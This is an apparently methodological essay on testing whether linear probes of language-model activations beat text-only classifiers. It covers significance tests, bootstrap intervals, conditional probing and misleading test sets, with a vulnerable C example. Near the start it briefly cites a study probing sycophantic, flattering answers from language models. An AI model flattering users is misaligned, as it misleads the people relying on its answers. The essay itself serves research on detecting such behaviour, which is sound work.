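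Small leads are also easy to overstate. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares probes for flattering answers with a TF-IDF classifier that received only the text of the answers. The probes led by 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC for one model and by 0.03 to 0.08 for another. The paper concludes that the activations contain some structure "not recoverable from text alone". But the lead may come from information in the prompt, which the TF-IDF classifier did not receive, and a stronger text classifier might match the probes.

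### The comparison in order

A fair comparison has five steps:

1. State the claim, and the smallest lead that would matter for it, before training anything.
2. Choose text baselines of increasing strength: length, code metrics, word counts, short token sequences and a fine-tuned code encoder.
3. Give every classifier the same training examples, the same text and the same splits, and spend similar effort on tuning each one.
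4. Choose the probe's layer, pooling and penalty using training data only.
5. Score all classifiers once on the same test examples, and report the differences with intervals.

Garg recommends choosing the baseline before looking at the probe's score. If no single baseline is obviously right, he suggests a nested series, each including the information in the one before. For code, the series could start with length alone, then add the other metrics, then add word counts. Readers can then see where the probe's lead shrinks.

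A probe can appear to beat a text classifier only because it was trained on more labels. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000. A probe trained on all the labels would therefore have a lead 0.068 larger over the 500-label classifier than over the one trained on the full set.

Tuning is harder to equalise. Wiryadi tried four pooling methods and three penalties at different layers, which allows 384 combinations in a model with 32 layers. All five selected probes used the strongest of the three penalties, so a stronger one might have worked better. A text classifier should be tuned with a similar search over its penalty, vocabulary and use of neighbouring tokens.

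Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests and compared them with the best of four text classifiers, based on single words, single words plus word pairs, short character sequences, or length. Choosing the best baseline by its test score gives it a slight advantage and so makes the test harder for the probe, whereas choosing the probe's layer the same way would bias the result in the probe's favour.

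This bias is smaller than in the earlier example with 100 test functions, but it could still produce a lead of one or two points by itself. On 1,000 pairs, a score near 0.80 has a standard error of 0.013, so the best of 32 equally good layers could score up to about 0.026 too high on average.

*Why2Speak* (2026) avoids the problem with nested cross-validation. An outer split sets aside test data, and inner splits of the remaining data determine the layer. The probe then trains on all of the remaining data and classifies the test data once. The choice of layer can be quite unstable. When Tsatsos selected it separately for eight largely overlapping training sets, the result for Qwen2.5-14B ranged from layer 27 to layer 45.

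### An interval for the difference

The probe and the text classifier rank the same pairs, so only the pairs on which they disagree affect the lead. Let $b$ be the number of pairs that only the probe ranks correctly, and $c$ the number that only the text classifier ranks correctly. With $n$ pairs, the lead and its standard error are

$$d=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n}-d^2\right)},$$

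and an approximate 95% interval is $d\pm1.96\,\text{SE}$.

Papers often give the two scores, $p$ and $q$, but not $b$ and $c$. If the classifiers' errors are independent, the standard error follows from the scores alone:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)+q(1-q)}{n}}.$$

On Cichoń and Dmitruk's 564 pairs of similar length, the probe scored 0.78 and TF-IDF scored 0.64. The probe's lead is 0.14 plus or minus 0.05, based on a standard error of 0.027. This is only a rough guide to the precision for a single probe, because the probe's score is a median over 67 models at their best layers. But noise of this size is very unlikely to explain the whole lead.

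Comparisons on smaller datasets are much less precise. Wiryadi's probe on Llama 3.1 8B ranked 63% of 147 pairs correctly. Suppose a hypothetical text classifier had ranked 55% correctly. The probe's lead would be 0.08, with a standard error of 0.057. The interval would run from −0.03 to 0.19, so the data could not distinguish this lead from zero.

Wiryadi gives an interval of 55.2 to 70.9% for the probe's score, which just excludes 55%. This could mislead readers because the interval doesn't account for the uncertainty in the text classifier's score.

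An interval that includes zero does not establish a tie either. In this example, the probe could be slightly worse than the text classifier or almost 20 points better. To claim a tie, researchers should first decide which differences are too small to matter, such as those below 0.05, and then check that the whole interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05.

### What happens when the errors overlap

Both classifiers may rely on some of the same cues, such as an added `if`, so they will probably fail on many of the same pairs. McNemar's test accounts for this by using only the $b+c$ pairs on which they disagree. If the two classifiers are equally good, each of these pairs is equally likely to favour either one. The p-value is the probability that $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as these pairs did.

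These two invented outcomes for 147 pairs have exactly the same scores, 93 correct for the probe and 81 for the text classifier:

| | Nearly independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 51 | 73 |
| Only the probe correct | 42 | 20 |
| Only the text classifier correct | 30 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 24 | 46 |
| Lead with 95% interval | 0.08 ± 0.11 | 0.08 ± 0.07 |
| McNemar's test | $p\approx0.2$ | $p\approx0.04$ |

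The lead is significant at the usual 5% level only if the two classifiers' errors overlap. For the 564 pairs, the interval could be as narrow as 3 points on either side if the text classifier were never right where the probe is wrong, or as wide as about 6 points if each tended to be right where the other is wrong. Publishing the four counts, or the score for every pair, would remove the need to guess.

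Similarity between test pairs widens the intervals. If one commit repairs the same mistake in five functions, the five pairs provide less evidence than five unrelated ones. With groups of $m$ pairs and a correlation of $\rho$ between outcomes in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. Groups of five with a correlation of 0.2 would widen the interval for the 564 pairs from about 5 points on either side to about 7.

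### Bootstrap intervals

McNemar's test works for correct and incorrect answers but not for AUROC. The bootstrap works for both:

1. Draw $n$ test pairs at random from the $n$ available, allowing the same pair to occur more than once.
2. Compute the probe's score and the text classifier's score on this sample, and subtract.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times.
4. Sort the differences and discard the lowest and highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% interval.

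Using the same sample for both classifiers preserves the overlap in their errors. If several pairs come from one project, step 1 should draw whole projects. For model-written code, it should draw prompts with all their solutions. With only a few projects or prompts, even this interval is unreliable.

The bootstrap treats the trained classifiers as fixed, so it misses the variation that comes from training on different data. Averaging over cross-validation folds doesn't fully solve this. Tsatsos points out that any two of his eight folds share six of their seven training groups, so their results are not independent and the usual interval is too narrow. He therefore relies more on agreement between four model families and on a separate test set.

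Testing many models or settings also produces some statistically significant leads by chance. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the Holm correction for a family of 120 tests. This correction compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

### How many pairs are enough

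The same formula gives the number of pairs needed to detect a lead of a given size. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, it is approximately

$$n\approx7.85\,\frac{D-d^2}{d^2},$$

where $D$ is the share of pairs on which exactly one classifier is right.

| True lead | Pairs needed if $D=0.45$ | Pairs needed if $D=0.20$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 170 | 70 |
| 0.08 | 540 | 240 |
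| 0.05 | 1,400 | 620 |
| 0.02 | 8,800 | 3,900 |

The 147 pairs in the example are therefore too few to detect a lead of 0.08 reliably, even if the classifiers make many of the same errors. A test set of that size can detect a lead of 0.14, unless the classifiers disagree often or many pairs come from the same projects.

### Estimating what the activations add

Conditional probing fits two classifiers, one on the text features alone and one on the text features concatenated with the activations. The conditional gain is the second classifier's score on held-out data minus the first's. The same bootstrap used to compare the text classifier with the probe gives an interval for this gain when applied to these two classifiers.

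In Hewitt and colleagues' notation, both inputs have the same number of coordinates. For code, the two inputs may differ greatly in size, such as 23 metrics and 4,096 activations. With 1,600 training functions, a classifier trained on both can fit chance patterns in the activations and do worse on new functions than one trained on the text features alone.

A simplified calculation shows how large this loss can be. Suppose that a few text features separate the two classes by $\delta=1.5$ standard deviations, and that the activations are pure noise. A classifier weights each coordinate by the difference between the class averages in $n$ training examples. If there are $k$ noise coordinates, all with a standard deviation of 1, its expected accuracy is about

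$$\Phi\left(\frac{\delta^2}{2\sqrt{\delta^2+4k/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The text features alone give 77%. Adding 4,000 noise coordinates with 1,600 training examples lowers this to 63%. If the activations did contain a little information, the loss from the noise could easily hide it.

A stronger penalty on the activations reduces the problem. In this example, halving the activations before training has a similar effect and brings accuracy back to 75%. For logistic regression, researchers can minimise

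$$\text{log loss}+\lambda_B\lVert w_B\rVert^2+\lambda_A\lVert w_A\rVert^2,$$

with separate penalties for the text weights $w_B$ and the activation weights $w_A$. They choose both penalties by cross-validation within the training data. A very large $\lambda_A$ gives back the text-only classifier, so the activations should then do little harm if they are useless.

Applying the same weight penalty to all features can also produce a misleading gain. TF-IDF values are often small, so the classifier needs large weights to use them, and the penalty discourages large weights. Standardised activations have larger values and need smaller weights. Because the activations also carry information about which words occur, adding them may help only by supplying that same information in a form that is penalised less. Tuning the text-only classifier's penalty separately prevents much of this.

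Two checks can expose a false gain. The first is to shuffle the activations between functions, which destroys their connection to the label. If a gain still remains on average, that points to an error in the procedure. The second is to repeat the two fits with activations from an untrained copy of the model, which should give a smaller gain than the trained model does.

Another option is to add only the probe's score, a single number summarising the activations, to the text features. Each training function's score must come from a probe that was not trained on that function, for example through cross-validation. Otherwise the scores on the training data are unrealistically good, and the combined classifier gives them too much weight.

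### Requests with misleading words

A test set can reverse the usual association between words and labels. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) did this for requests to AI assistants that can use outside tools. Its probes used the model's state at the end of the prompt to predict whether a request needs outside information, whether it requires further processing, and whether it changes anything in an outside system.

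One misleading request mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests a search of live inventory, but the answer is in the request. All classifiers trained on the same 1,600 ordinary requests, and an answer counted as correct only if all three predictions were right:

| Classifier | 920 ordinary requests | 220 misleading requests |
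|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.02% | 60.45% |
| Bag-of-words | 83.26% | 38.64% |
| Words and character sequences | 85.98% | 35.91% |
| Sentence encoder | 84.13% | 37.27% |

The probe's lead over bag-of-words doubled from 11 to 22 points, which suggests that the probe relies less on the misleading words than bag-of-words does. But the probe's own accuracy fell by 34 points, so it apparently relies on some of them too, unless the misleading requests are also harder in other ways. As a share of bag-of-words' errors, the probe's lead shrank from 64% to 36%, so whether the lead seems to grow or shrink depends on the measure.

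If the errors are independent, the 22-point lead has an interval of about 9 points on either side, so it is clearly above zero. The separate predictions are less certain. On the 77 requests with misleading words about outside information, the probe led the best text classifier by 8 points, with an interval of about 15 points on either side.

The way the requests were made may also favour the probe. GPT-5 wrote them, Claude Sonnet 5 predicted their labels and checked them for ambiguity, and Choo and colleagues kept only those that passed. This filtering removes mistakes, but it may also select requests that language models in general find easy. Choo and colleagues describe the results as a targeted stress test partly for this reason.

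Keeping only the examples that a text classifier gets wrong creates a worse bias. Suppose two classifiers are both 70% accurate and their errors are independent. On the examples that the first gets wrong, the second is still right 70% of the time, so it leads by 70 points although neither is more accurate overall. Researchers should therefore write misleading examples according to a rule and keep them whatever the baseline predicts.

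Tsatsos used a different design, in which the alarming words occur in both classes during training as well. For example, one prompt asks how to kill a Python process and another how to kill a person. The probes beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On prompts from other sources the lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, so one misleading test set may not be enough to measure the margin.

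### Misleading test code

The same idea works for code if alarming and reassuring tokens occur equally often in secure and insecure functions:

| | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming tokens | `strcpy` copies a short constant into a large buffer | `strcpy` copies user input of any length |
| Reassuring tokens | A correct bounds check precedes `memcpy` | A bounds check precedes `memcpy` but uses the wrong size |

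A classifier that relies only on these tokens gets half the functions right. It gets all of them wrong in the two misleading groups, secure code with alarming tokens and insecure code with reassuring ones. This version of `set_name` belongs to the second of those groups:

```c
void set_name(struct user *u, const char *src, size_t n) {
    if (n > sizeof(*u))
        return;
    memcpy(u->name, src, n);
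}
```

The check compares `n` with the size of the whole record instead of the size of the field. If the record has other fields, a long name can overwrite them. The function contains the same reassuring tokens as the repaired version and is almost the same length.

A function called `safe_copy` may be insecure, so researchers should test the effect of names separately. They can test each function with neutral names and with names typical of the opposite class, which Rahman and colleagues found much more damaging than random ones. Wiryadi cites a finding that trivial rewrites, such as renaming a variable, reversed GPT-4 and PaLM 2's security classifications in 17 to 26% of cases.

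New names, or entirely new functions, also make it harder for a model to recognise code from its training data. Cichoń and Dmitruk note that most of the public benchmarks they used are older than the models they tested, so they could not rule out that the models recognised the code.

Researchers should remove comments from both the training and test code for all classifiers. To match length, they can write repairs that replace code instead of adding to it. Where this is impossible, they can add harmless statements, but they need to use the same kinds of statements in secure and insecure functions so that the padding doesn't become a surface cue. The secure version should be longer in half of the pairs.

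Security tests can supply the labels. For example, a test can call `set_name` with a name that is too long and check whether the neighbouring field changes. Researchers should finalise the labels and the set of functions before scoring any probe on the set, and use it only for testing. The probe's own score matters as much as its lead over the text classifier. If the probe scores below 0.5 on the misleading functions, it is following the misleading tokens, even if the text classifier does worse.

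### Which text classifier does the probe have to beat?

A lenient standard requires the probe to outperform a baseline built from a list of surface features. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) applies this standard to a probe that predicts which steps in a model's reasoning matter. A regression on several surface features did better than chance but much worse than the probe. The paper concludes that the importance of a step is "irreducible to surface-level token statistics". The experiment supports this only for linear combinations of the features in the regression.

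A strict standard requires the probe to beat every text classifier it is compared with. Jung and colleagues applied this standard to probes that predicted what kind of event would come next in stories written by language models, such as a change in a relationship. They also trained the same kind of classifier on two embeddings of the story so far, each with 3,072 coordinates, a size chosen to be closer to that of the activations. The probes predicted event types better than chance at least four events ahead, but they beat both text classifiers only for the next event. Under a more lenient standard, the later predictions might have seemed equally good evidence.

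The argument for using a strong baseline is that if a text classifier matches the probe's score, cues in the text are a simpler explanation for that score. Beating a weak baseline doesn't rule out cues that the baseline cannot use. Results by category are also useful. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes for different reasoning steps beat the best text classifier overall, but the classifier did slightly better on steps that break a problem into parts, which have stereotyped wording. A vulnerability probe could similarly outperform a text classifier on average but do worse on SQL injection.

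No probe can meet the strict standard if it is taken literally, though, because a program that runs the language model and then applies the probe is itself a text-only classifier, and it always ties with the probe. Researchers could also fine-tune larger and larger models on the same labels until one beats the probe. The standard therefore needs a stated limit on the baseline, such as a maximum model size and no access to the probed model's weights or activations.

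The lenient standard suits the claim that activations add information beyond particular surface features, such as length and word counts. The conditional gain tests that claim more directly than a difference between two scores. The strict standard, combined with misleading test code, is better suited to the claim that a model computes something about security beyond surface cues. A probe that scores below a fine-tuned encoder but stays well above 0.5 on misleading functions would still give that second claim some support.

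Someone choosing a detector for practical use also needs the strict standard, because if a text classifier finds as many flaws at the same rate of false alarms, the activations offer no advantage in accuracy, whatever the model represents. This comparison should assume the share of vulnerable code expected in practice and account for the cost of running each classifier.
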